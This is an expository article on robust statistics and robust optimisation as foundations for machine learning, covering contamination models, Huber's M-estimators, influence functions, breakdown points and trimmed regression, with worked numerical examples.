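# Robust statistics and robust optimisation as foundations for machine learning

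## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be robust?

A statistical method or learning algorithm is robust if it still works tolerably well when the assumptions behind it are somewhat wrong. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, defined robustness as the insensitivity of a procedure's answers to departures from ideal assumptions "of a kind which occur in practice". No method withstands every departure, so calling an algorithm robust means little without specifying what may go wrong and by how much.

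Two bodies of theory make robustness precise. Robust statistics deals with estimation from data that is partly wrong. Robust optimisation deals with decisions whose inputs are known only to lie within a given range. Machine learning draws on both because training a model is both an estimation problem and an optimisation problem.

### Loss, risk and the worst case

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model and z for one example, such as a photograph with its label. The loss ℓ(θ, z) is the penalty for the model's error on that one example. The risk is the average loss over the distribution P from which examples come:

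R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ, z)]

Nobody can compute the risk directly, since P is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ in the place of P and solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

Most training in machine learning is some version of seeking the decision with the lowest expected loss under a given distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the theoretical basis of this approach to stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955.

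A minimax problem replaces the average with the worst case:

min over θ of max over z in Z of ℓ(θ, z)

Here Z is the set of possible values of z. For each θ, an imagined opponent picks the most damaging z in Z, and the solution is the θ that minimises this damage. This formulation uses no probabilities, but a later section covers problems in which the opponent picks a distribution from an "ambiguity set".

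Five measurements of a rod are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres, and the task is to choose one number θ under the squared loss (θ − z)². ERM minimises the average loss over the five measurements, which gives their mean, 10. Minimax minimises the largest loss over all z between 8 and 12, which gives the midpoint, also 10, with a worst-case loss of 4.

Suppose a clerk types 120 instead of 12. The mean rises to 31.6, far above every correct value. If the clerk types 1,200, the mean jumps to 247.6. Each extra unit of error moves the mean by a fifth of a unit, or by 1/n of a unit with n measurements, so one bad value can move the mean any distance. The median, the middle value in order of size, stays at 10 throughout. The minimax choice is the midpoint of the range, so with values from 8 to 120 it is 64, which is worse than the mean. Preparing for the worst case therefore doesn't protect against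 bad data, and the two traditions treat such data in opposite ways, as a later section explains.

The trouble is not peculiar to averages. Least-squares regression, which is ERM with the squared loss, has the same weakness.

### How training data and later use part company

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) assumes that the training data resemble the data the model will be used on. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways this assumption can fail. A hospital that trains a model to predict how long patients will stay can illustrate them.

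- It may have too few patients on record. The sample is honest, but it differs from P by chance, and the model fits accidents of the sample. This is overfitting.
- The patients may change after training, because the hospital opens a new ward or sells the model to a clinic in another country. The training data came from P, and the model now faces some other distribution. This is distribution shift.
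- The records may have been wrong from the start. The model will face P, but the training data came from a corrupted version of it. This is contamination.

More data of the same kind cures overfitting but does not help with a shift. It does not remove contamination either, because the new records contain the same share of errors as the old ones. Contamination also affects the model during training, whereas overfitting and shift cause harm once the model has been trained. A real project can have all three problems at once, but most of the theory treats them one at a time.

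Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected the available figures on how much contamination to expect in real data. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors. In readings of seismograms by different stations, 5% were certainly wrong and another 2% suspect. For industrial data the usual range was from under 1% to 20%, and one set of about 3,000 points with no visible fault was considered exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values are the rule. These were scattered checks on data of that era and are weak evidence about text scraped from the web, but they suggest that a contamination fraction of a few per cent is ordinary.

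A value far from the rest is not necessarily an error. Hampel gives the example of incomes. Someone who wants the average income cannot exclude the very rich, because their incomes are real and belong in the average. Robust methods suit problems that concern the bulk of the data.

### Three models of contamination

To prove anything about bad data, theorists must specify what it can look like. They usually assume that an adversary chooses it. The adversary need not be real, because an estimate that stays accurate under the worst choice will also stay accurate under accidental corruption of the same size. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) presents the following definitions together. In them, P is again the distribution of interest and ε is the contamination fraction. Points that come from P are inliers and the rest are outliers.

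- Huber's mixture: the n points are independent draws from (1−ε)P + εH, where H is any distribution the adversary likes. Each point is an inlier with probability 1−ε and otherwise comes from H.
- The total-variation ball: the n points are independent draws from some distribution Q, which the adversary may choose freely as long as its total variation distance from P is at most ε. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.
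- The strong model: n independent draws come from P itself. The adversary inspects them, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place.

Huber's model is the weakest. Its adversary can only add outliers, while the total-variation adversary can also delete inliers. Mixing in a share ε of any distribution changes the probability of an event by at most ε, so every Huber mixture lies inside the total-variation ball, but the ball also contains distributions that no such mixture can produce. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain disease and ε is 5%. Under Huber's model, at least 4.75% of the data (95% of 5%) still comes from patients with the disease. Under the total-variation model, the adversary can remove all of them.

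The strong adversary can imitate the total-variation adversary, except when doing so requires replacing more points than it is allowed to. It pairs each draw x from P with a draw y from Q so that the two are equal as often as possible, which means with probability at least 1−ε, and replaces x with y wherever they differ. The number of differences is random. With 1,000 points and ε at 5%, the strong adversary may replace 50 points, but the number required will exceed 50 nearly half the time. If the total-variation adversary is limited to 2.5%, the expected number falls to 25, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the number required almost never exceeds 50. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this halved limit to prove that adversaries who see the sample are harder to resist.

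When data are plentiful, an adversary gains little from seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm that copes with an adversary who cannot see the sample can be converted into one that copes with an adversary who can. The new algorithm collects a larger sample and runs the old one on n points picked from it at random. The adversary can tailor the corruption to the larger sample but cannot foresee which points the algorithm will use.

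The drawback is the size of that larger sample. The theorem requires on the order of n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴ points, where d is the number of values into which the adversary can turn a given point and δ is the tolerated difference in the probability of success. For n = 100, the factor n⁴ alone is 100 million. That bound may well be loose, but some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of a distribution spread evenly over an unknown subset of k possible values, where the task is to estimate the size of the subset. Leaving logarithmic factors aside, about √k samples are enough against an adversary who deletes points without seeing the sample, but about k are necessary against one who sees it first. This is because a small sample gives information about the subset's size mainly through repeated values, and an adversary who sees the few repeats can delete them. Canonne,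 Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, had already found a similar gap in testing the mean of a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

The equivalence holds only between adversaries who can make the same kinds of change. The strong model is equivalent to the total-variation ball, and Huber's model is equivalent to one in which the adversary adds points after seeing the sample, which security researchers call data poisoning. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) first proved the equivalence for Huber's model. Because its adversary cannot delete points, Huber's model remains weaker than the strong and total-variation models, however much data there is.

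### Why more data does not remove the error

In ordinary statistics, the error of a good estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Under contamination, the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on ε. Diakonikolas and Kane give a short proof of this that works even in Huber's model, the mildest of the three.

Suppose data come from one of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, whose centres lie a small distance Δ apart and whose densities are p₁ and p₂. An adversary adds outliers exactly where the other curve's density is higher than that of the true curve. For the right value of Δ, the result is the same mixture whichever curve is true, with a density proportional to the larger of p₁ and p₂ at each point. Even with unlimited data, a statistician could determine the mixture but not which curve the original data came from.

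Δ is set by requiring the outliers to make up exactly a share ε, which puts the two curves at total variation distance ε/(1−ε). For ε = 5%, this distance is about 0.053 and Δ is roughly 0.13. Any number the statistician reports therefore misses one of the two centres by at least Δ/2, about 0.066 standard deviations.

For comparison, the random error of a clean mean is 1/√n, which falls to 0.066 at about 230 observations. Beyond a few hundred observations, 5% contamination can cause more error than chance, and at a million, where the random error is 0.001, it can cause about 66 times as much. In one dimension, the median's error is within a constant factor of the best achievable.

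The floor on the error also depends on what the statistician may assume about the inliers. For Gaussian data it is proportional to ε. If the only assumption is that the standard deviation is at most σ, the floor rises to the order of σ√ε, because a fraction ε of the inliers may then lie as far as σ/√ε from the rest. These points contribute ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean, or about 0.22σ at ε = 5%, and an adversary can delete them without being detected. With no assumption at all, they could lie anywhere, so no estimate of the mean has any guarantee. Diakonikolas and Kane explain, before giving any positive results, that robust estimation of a mean always requires some prior belief about what good data look like.

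### Where the two traditions came from

People trimmed extreme values from their data long before there was a theory of it; an anonymous French article discussed trimming before averaging in 1821. Box brought the word "robust" into statistics in 1953, and the theory began with a 1960 paper by John Tukey. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was apparently the first to see how sharply some standard methods react to departures from their assumptions that are too small to notice.

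Tukey's example mixed normal data with a small share of normal data three times as spread out. At a share of 10%, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, so the best method would need only about 70 observations to match what the mean gets from 100. Measures of spread are even more sensitive to contamination. Ronald Fisher had shown in 1920 that on exactly normal data the standard deviation beats the mean absolute deviation, which has an efficiency of only 88%. In Tukey's mixture, as Hampel reports with a correction by Huber, the mean absolute deviation becomes the better method once contamination reaches 0.18%, which is too little to notice by looking at the data.

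Peter Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, introduced the mixture model and derived estimators that lie between the mean and the median and are the most robust possible under the paper's definition. Frank Hampel, who developed ways of measuring robustness from 1968 onwards, wrote in an introduction to the paper's 1992 reprint that Huber had given the first comprehensive mathematical definition of what it means for a model to hold approximately.

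The founders of robust statistics disagreed about how to achieve robustness. Tukey held that it belongs to the procedure, which should trim or down-weight suspect observations. Box thought that statisticians should leave the data alone and build a model that allows for the errors. Huber recalls Box reminding Tukey at a meeting that Box had invented the term and could define it as he pleased.

Robust optimisation developed separately, in inventory and production planning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a seller who must order goods before knowing the demand, and who knows only its mean and variance. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and looked for the best decision when the unknown inputs may take any value in a given set. Few people followed this up until the 1990s, when Laurent El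 Ghaoui, Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others revived it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, credit the approach to Soyster and say that the early work of the revival focused mainly on whether a computer can solve the resulting problems in reasonable time. That focus made the subject usable, because a constraint that must hold for every value in a set amounts to infinitely many constraints.

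## How does Huber's M-estimation limit the effect of outliers?

One typing error can move a mean any distance because the mean minimises a sum of squared deviations, and squaring makes a large deviation count for far more than a small one. In a 1964 paper, Peter Huber still minimised a sum over the data but replaced the square with a different function. He called the resulting estimates M-estimators, short for "maximum likelihood-type".

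### From maximum likelihood to M-estimation

Suppose each observation xᵢ is an unknown centre θ plus an error, and the errors have density f. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable, which means maximising the product of the values f(xᵢ − θ). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

min over θ of Σᵢ −log f(xᵢ − θ)

If the errors are normal, −log f(t) is t²/2 plus a constant, and the solution is the mean. If their density falls off like e^(−|t|), −log f(t) is |t| plus a constant, and the solution is the median. Choosing a loss therefore means assuming how often large errors occur. An error of ten standard deviations almost never happens under a normal distribution, so least squares will shift θ a long way to avoid one.

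Huber dropped the requirement that the loss come from a density anyone believes in. An M-estimator minimises Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ) for a chosen function ρ or, where ρ has a derivative ψ, solves

Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0

The value ψ(xᵢ − θ) is the pull of one observation on the estimate, and the estimate is the θ at which the pulls sum to zero. For the mean, ψ(t) = t, so the pull grows without limit as an observation moves away from θ. For the median, ψ(t) is +1 or −1, so the pull depends only on which side of θ the observation lies.

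The Huber loss combines the two:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k

The derivative of Huber's loss, ψ(t), equals t between −k and k and stays at −k or k beyond that range. Observations near the centre therefore affect the estimate in proportion to their distance from it, as in a mean, while distant ones have a fixed effect however far away they are, as in a median. The estimate approaches the mean as the threshold k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero.

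### A worked example

Take the measurements 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 50, with errors on a scale of 1 and k = 1. The mean is 16.75 and the median is 10.15. For the Huber estimate, suppose that the first five values lie within 1 of θ and that 50 lies beyond. The pulls then balance when

(50.5 − 5θ) + 1 = 0

where 50.5 is the sum of the five good values. The solution is θ = 10.3, which fits the supposition. If 50 becomes 5,000, the mean jumps to 841.75. The Huber estimate stays at 10.3, because the outlier's pull was already at its cap.

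With more data nobody knows in advance which observations lie beyond the threshold. Iteratively reweighted least squares finds out by repetition. It rewrites the pull ψ(r) of a residual r = x − θ as w × r, with weight w = 1 if |r| ≤ k and w = k/|r| otherwise. For fixed weights, the balancing θ is a weighted average:

θ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The method computes weights from a starting guess, takes the weighted average, and repeats both steps until θ settles. Starting from the median, the value 50 has a residual of 39.85, so its weight is 1/39.85, or about 0.0251. The other five weights are 1. The new estimate is (50.5 + 0.0251 × 50)/5.0251, or about 10.2993, and a second round gives 10.299996. Starting from the mean takes more rounds, the first of which gives 11.64, but it leads to the same answer because the Huber loss is convex and has no false minima here. In regression, each round is a weighted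 least-squares fit.

### Huber's theorem

Capping the pull of outliers is one of many rules that seem sensible, as is trimming. Huber proved that his rule, the cap, is the best by a particular criterion. He assumed that the data come from the mixture (1−ε)Φ + εH, shifted by θ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is known, and H may be any distribution symmetric about zero.

For large n, an M-estimate has a variance of about V/n, where

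V(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ²] / (E_F[ψ′])²

Huber judged each estimator by the largest V that any permitted H could cause. He proved that the Huber estimator, with k chosen to suit ε, has the smallest worst-case V among all M-estimators that meet mild regularity conditions. He also extended the result to all translation-invariant estimators, meaning those that shift by a when every observation shifts by a.

Because H is symmetric, θ stays at the centre of the contaminated distribution. The competing estimators therefore all converge to θ, and variance alone measures their error. The comparison uses large-sample variance because there is a small chance that every observation in a finite sample is an outlier. By moving the outliers outwards, an adversary can then make the actual variance of any estimator that stays within the range of the data arbitrarily large.

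For ε = 10% the best k is about 1.14. The formula for V gives these values:

| Estimator | V on clean normal data | Worst V at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |

On clean data, the Huber estimator needs about 8% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. A poor guess at the contamination fraction ε raises its variance only slightly. Many statisticians use k = 1.345, which needs only about 5% more observations than the mean on clean data and has a worst-case asymptotic variance V of 1.50 at 10% contamination.

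### Why the proof works

In *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, Donoho and Montanari (2015) describe the problem as a game in which a statistician picks ψ, an opponent picks the error distribution F, and V is the statistician's loss. The proof finds a ψ and an F such that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

For a known F, the best possible V is 1/I(F), where I(F) is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data from F can locate the centre. The opponent therefore wants the distribution with the least information. In this "least favourable" distribution, the density is

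f₀(x) = (1−ε)/√(2π) × e^(−ρ(x))

where ρ is the Huber loss. It is a scaled normal curve between −k and k and has exponential tails outside. The opponent may choose it because ρ(x) is never larger than x²/2, so f₀ is nowhere below (1−ε) times the normal density. The excess is the outliers, all of which lie beyond ±k.

Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for f₀, because −log f₀ is the Huber loss plus a constant. No regular estimator therefore has a lower asymptotic variance when the data follow f₀.

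No F gives the Huber estimator a larger V than the distribution with density f₀ does. Outliers add at most εk² to the numerator of V, since |ψ| never exceeds k. They cannot reduce the denominator below the inliers' contribution, since ψ never decreases. V reaches both limits when every outlier lies beyond ±k, as is the case under f₀. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) gives the general version, in which any symmetric density with a concave logarithm can replace the normal.

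The least favourable distribution has much lighter tails than Huber had expected. Very distant outliers are easy to tell from inliers, so someone who knew the distribution could discount them. Moderate outliers that blend into the tails destroy more information.

The threshold follows from the requirement that f₀ have a total probability of 1. With φ for the normal density, each exponential tail contributes (1−ε)φ(k)/k, and the condition becomes

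2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε)

The solution is k ≈ 1.40 at ε = 5% and k ≈ 1.14 at ε = 10%, so the cap is lower when the statistician expects more contamination.

### The scale of the errors

The worked example assumed that the scale of the errors was known. A threshold of 1 is a thousand times larger when lengths are measured in metres than when they are measured in millimetres, so in practice statisticians divide the residuals by an estimated scale before applying ψ.

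The ordinary standard deviation is a poor choice of scale because outliers inflate it, which raises the cap meant to limit their effect. In the example it is 16.3, which raises the cap from 1 to 16.3 and the Huber estimate from 10.3 to 13.4. If the outlier is 5,000 instead of 50, the standard deviation rises to 2,037 and the estimate to about 418.

A common substitute is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the observations from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. In this example the scaled MAD is 0.30, and the Huber estimate is about 10.18 whether the last value is 50 or 5,000. The scaled MAD can still be biased by outliers. If 10% of the data are distant outliers, split evenly between the two sides, it overstates the inliers' standard deviation by about 13%, however large the sample.

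### Outliers on one side

Real errors are often mostly in one direction. For example, a clerk who types an extra zero makes a number larger. In the worked example, the good values average 10.1, but one outlier raises the estimate to 10.3 even though its influence is capped. More data does not remove this bias, and Huber's variance criterion does not measure it.

Huber's paper has a second theorem for this case. It allows any H, symmetric or not, and judges estimators by their worst bias in large samples. Among translation-invariant estimators the winner is the median. The worst H puts all the outliers on one side, which moves the median to the point b where

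(1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2

At a contamination fraction of ε = 5%, the median's worst bias is 0.066 standard deviations. This equals the lower bound from the previous section, so no estimator has a smaller worst bias. At ε = 10%, the median's worst bias is 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the Huber estimator with k = 1.14. Huber's two theorems therefore lead to different estimators for the same contamination fraction.

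Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, showed how much the neglected bias can matter. They simulated 10,000 normal samples per setting, put all the outliers four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the usual 95% confidence interval around the Huber estimate with k = 1.345. At 10% contamination, 91% of the intervals contained the true centre when n was 20, but only 39% did when n was 200, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. At 20% contamination and n = 200, practically none contained the true centre.

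Their remedy was to minimise the length of an interval that keeps its nominal coverage under any contamination of the given size, which accounts for both bias and variance. The best ψ was nearly identical to Huber's, but with a lower threshold k that depends on the sample size. For 95% intervals at 10% contamination, k should be 0.79 with 20 observations, 0.53 with 100 and 0.34 with 500. As the sample grows, bias matters more relative to variance, so the best estimator moves towards the median. This seems the right way to reconcile Huber's theorems, though it still requires a guess at ε.

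Fraiman and colleagues also tried the method on Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the travel time of light. In coded units, 64 of them lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. The standard confidence interval from all the data runs from 23.57 to 28.85, and the robust one runs from 25.78 to 28.86. Newcomb used his judgement to drop −44 and keep −2, and the standard interval from the remaining 65 values is almost the same as the robust one.

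Judging which values are outliers works less well when they don't stand out. In 1,000 simulated data sets, Fraiman and colleagues placed a tenth of the values about two standard deviations above the centre. Standard confidence intervals contained the true centre 38% of the time, or 34% when apparent outliers were removed first. The robust intervals designed for 10% contamination contained it 97% of the time.

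Tukey's version of ψ instead lets the pull of very distant observations fall back to zero. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) proved in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* that Tukey's estimator converges to the true centre even when the contamination is one-sided, while the Huber estimator and the median generally do not. The proof requires the outliers to move ever further from the inliers as the sample grows, so it doesn't contradict the floor on the error. Valid confidence intervals would also need a scale estimate that converges to the right value, and the MAD does not. Tukey's loss is not convex, so the estimate can depend on the starting guess.

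### When there are many parameters

Huber's theorem concerns one unknown number. Donoho and Montanari extended the analysis to linear regression with m observations per parameter, where m stays fixed as both numbers grow. They assumed normally distributed predictors and found that the worst variance of the best-tuned Huber estimator is

1 / (I(F₀) − 1/m)

where F₀ is the least favourable distribution. With one parameter and unlimited data, 1/m vanishes and Huber's value returns. At ε = 10% that value is 1.49, but with two observations per parameter it rises to 5.84. At about 19% contamination I(F₀) falls to 1/2, and the worst variance becomes infinite. Modern models often have more parameters than observations, a case outside even this extension, so the theorem is at most a loose guide to training them.

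### The Huber loss in machine learning

Machine learning researchers nevertheless use the loss widely, usually without the theorem's assumptions. For example, AI developers use it to fit scaling laws, curves that predict a large model's loss from the results of smaller training runs. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), the most common choice is the Huber loss on the log scale with k = 0.001, which caps the influence of any error above about 0.1%. If most errors exceed that, the fit is close to minimising absolute errors.

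Other researchers choose very different thresholds. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses 0.1, a hundred times as large. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses 1.4826 times the MAD of the measured losses rather than of the residuals. The paper notes that when the losses vary much more than the noise, this threshold becomes so large that the method reduces to ordinary least squares. The practical harm may be small, since in the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), replacing the Huber loss with squared or absolute error changed the fitted laws less than many other choices did.

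The Huber loss is also standard in value learning, the part of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The model compares its estimate with a target made up of the reward just received and its own estimate for the next situation. Early in training, these targets can be very wrong. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, capped the resulting errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that modern implementations usually use the Huber loss. Limiting each error's influence in this way resembles gradient clipping, which a later section covers.

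Patterson, Liao and White (2022) point out in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that the usual update rules do not minimise any known loss, even with the cap. They derive algorithms that do minimise a Huber version of the error. But because the value is an average, capping the effect of a rare but real large reward can distort it. Suppose a move earns a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Its value is 1, but the Huber estimate with k = 1 is 0.11.

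## How can the robustness of an estimator be measured?

Huber's theorems compare estimators at a contamination fraction that the statistician has to guess. In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Frank Hampel introduced two measures that don't require this guess. The influence function measures the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contamination that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

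### The influence function

Let T(F) be the value that an estimator approaches as it receives more and more data from a distribution F. Replace a small share t of F with copies of a single value x. The influence function is the resulting change in T, per unit of contamination, as t shrinks to zero:

IF(x) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here Δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) described the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

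An M-estimator is the point T at which the pulls ψ balance, so after contamination the new estimate Tₜ satisfies

(1−t) E_F[ψ(X − Tₜ)] + t ψ(x − Tₜ) = 0

Differentiate this at t = 0. The change in the weights contributes ψ(x − T), because the average pull under F was already zero. The movement of the estimate contributes −E_F[ψ′(X − T)] × IF(x). The two must cancel, which gives

IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E_F[ψ′(X − T)]

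or ψ(x)/E[ψ′] when the centre is at zero. An M-estimator with a capped pull therefore has a capped influence.

On standard normal data, the mean has ψ(x) = x and E[ψ′] = 1, so its influence is x, which is unbounded. For the Huber estimator, E[ψ′] is the share of the data within the threshold k. For k = 1.345, that share is 82%, and the maximum influence is 1.345/0.82, or about 1.64. The median's ψ jumps from −1 to 1 at the centre, so E[ψ′] is twice the density there, about 0.80, and the maximum influence is 1/0.80, or 1.25. Adding one value of 1,000 to 100 such measurements moves the mean by about 10, the Huber estimate by about 0.016 and the median by about 0.013.

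The influence function also gives an estimator's precision. In a large sample, the error of the estimate is roughly the average of the influences of the n points, so its variance is the average of IF(x)² divided by n. The average of IF(x)² is the V of Huber's theorem. On normal data, V is 1.57 times as large for the median as for the mean, so the median's efficiency is 1/1.57, or 64%. The Huber estimator's efficiency is 95%.

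Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, presents two theorems of Hampel's on the trade-off between an estimator's maximum influence and its variance. The first shows that the median has the smallest possible maximum influence among location M-estimators in a very broad class. The second shows that for any higher limit on influence, Huber's estimator has the smallest variance on normal data when its tuning constant k is set to match the limit. Hampel arrived at Huber's estimator without assuming symmetric contamination or a value for the contamination fraction ε.

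### The breakdown point

One measure of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest share of the n data points that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave this definition, the usual one for finite samples, in 1983. The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, which is close to zero in a large sample, and that of the median is about 1/2. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest tenths of the data and averages the rest, so it breaks down once the outliers on one side exceed a tenth of the data.

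| Estimator | Maximum influence | Efficiency | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 100% | 0 |
| Median | 1.25 | 64% | 50% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 94% | 10% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.64 | 95% | 50% |

The influence and efficiency figures are for normal data. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the 50% in the last row holds for any symmetric loss whose ψ is bounded and never decreases. The proof assumes a scale estimate that a few outliers cannot inflate without limit, such as the MAD.

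No sensible estimator has a breakdown point above 50%. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, illustrate why with the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. Either the first three values or the last three could be the genuine data, with the other three corrupted. An estimator that shifts along with its data would give estimates λ apart for the two halves, so as λ grows, its estimate for the whole sample must end up far from at least one of them.

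Davies and Gather also show that an estimator can easily exceed this limit if it doesn't have to shift with the data. Their example fits a slope by least squares, then restricts the result to between −n and n, where n is the number of data points. Its breakdown point is 100%, because corrupted data can't push the estimate outside that range. But with 1,000 data points, a single outlier can still move the slope to 1,000.

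### What each measure misses

The influence function is a derivative that measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination, so it does not show how much contamination an estimator can tolerate before it breaks down. At the normal distribution, the 10% trimmed mean and the Huber estimator with k = 1.28 have the same influence function, but the trimmed mean breaks down at 10% contamination and the Huber estimator at 50%.

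The breakdown point ignores any finite bias, however large. For example, the median does not break down at 45% contamination, but on normal data its worst bias is then 1.34 standard deviations, which would make it useless for most purposes.

Together, the maximum influence and the breakdown point give a rough picture of an estimator's worst bias at intermediate levels of contamination. Multiplying the maximum influence by the contaminated fraction ε approximates this bias. Loh quotes a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that the approximation works well up to a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable up to half. For the median, which has a breakdown point of 50%, the approximation gives 0.16 at ε = 12.5%, where the true worst bias is 0.18. At 25% it gives 0.31 against a true 0.43, and at 45% it gives 0.56 against 1.34.

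### One bad input defeats Huber regression

In regression an outlier can have a wrong output, a wrong input, or both. For a regression M-estimator with inputs x and output y, the influence function is

IF(x, y) = M⁻¹ ψ(y − xᵀθ) x

where M is a matrix that depends on the distribution of the inputs and errors. A bounded ψ limits the effect of the residual, but the factor x remains, and it has no limit. Statisticians call a point with an extreme input a leverage point, because it acts on the line like a weight at the end of a long arm.

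Take five points on the line y = x, with inputs 1 to 5, and add a bad point with input 100 and output 0. Fit a slope b through the origin with the Huber loss and k = 1. At the correct slope of 1, the bad point's residual is −100. The loss caps its pull at 1, but the input then multiplies the pull by 100. The five good points can muster a pull of at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 between them. The fit balances at

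15 − b = 10,000b

so b is about 0.0015. Ordinary least squares gives 0.0055, so the Huber loss has not helped at all. Nor would a look at the residuals expose the culprit: the bad point misses the fitted line by only 0.15, while the good ones miss it by 1 to 5. By moving the bad point further out, an adversary can produce any slope, which makes the breakdown point of Huber regression 1/n.

One repair is to give points with large inputs less weight. If each point's weight is 1/|x|, the bad point's total pull is at most 1 and the slope becomes 0.93. However, a correct point at (100, 100), which would be the most informative in the data set, also loses weight. Loh also gives a lower bound on the maximum influence of such weighted estimators. For p independent standard normal inputs, the bound is roughly 1.25√p, or about 12.5 with 100 inputs, so the protection weakens as the number of inputs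 grows.

### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares, proposed by Peter Rousseeuw in the 1980s, ignores the points that fit worst. It chooses the θ that minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. Usually h is a little over half of n, which gives a breakdown point close to 50%. With h = 4 in the example, the slope b = 1 fits four points perfectly and the bad point doesn't count.

The minimum is hard to find. Each choice of h points has its own least-squares fit, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 points out of 100. The usual algorithm starts from some line, keeps the h points closest to it, refits, and repeats. No step can make the fit worse, but the algorithm may stop at a fit that is not the best one. If it starts from the least-squares slope of 0.0055, the closest four points are the bad one and the good ones with inputs 1, 2 and 3. Refitting to these gives a slope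 of 0.0014, the closest four points remain the same, and the algorithm stops with a sum of squares of about 14, although the minimum is 0.

Practitioners therefore try many starting lines, each drawn through a few random points. With p parameters, a start needs p points, and all of them should be uncontaminated. If 20% of the data are contaminated, about one start in nine meets this condition when p = 10, but only one in 70,000 does when p = 50.

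Least trimmed squares is also inefficient on clean data. When h is half of n, its efficiency is about 7%, so it needs about 14 times as many observations as ordinary least squares to reach the same precision.

### Redescending losses and MM-estimators

Redescending losses are those, like Tukey's, whose ψ falls back to zero far from the centre. Tukey's ψ, known as the bisquare, is

ψ(t) = t(1 − t²/c²)² if |t| ≤ c, and 0 otherwise

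Tukey's biweight estimator with c = 4.685 is 95% efficient on normal data, as is the Huber estimator with k = 1.345, but the biweight gives zero weight to distant outliers.

Applied to the six points above, the bisquare has a solution at b = 1, where the bad point's residual of −100 is far outside c. It has another near b = 0.0008, where the line passes close to the bad point and the good points have too little influence to move it away. The total loss is about 3.7 at the correct slope and 12.3 at the wrong one, so the global minimum is at the correct slope, but an algorithm that starts from least squares will settle on the wrong one. Letting ψ fall makes this kind of failure possible, but a convex loss can never eliminate the influence of a distant point.

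MM-estimators, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, combine the two methods. They begin with a fit that has a high breakdown point, such as least trimmed squares, and use its residuals to compute a robust scale. They then hold that scale fixed and minimise a redescending loss, starting from the initial fit. The initial fit makes the estimator resistant to leverage points, and the final step raises its efficiency to 95%. The computational problem remains, however, because the result depends on a good initial fit.

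### Tracing a model's output to its training data

Hampel's derivative has acquired a second use. Instead of asking how much any point could affect an estimate, machine learning researchers ask which training examples did affect a particular output. This is training data attribution. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer the question, but at a prohibitive cost. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed using influence functions to estimate the answer. For a model with parameters θ trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a query z′ by about

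(1/n) ∇ℓ(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

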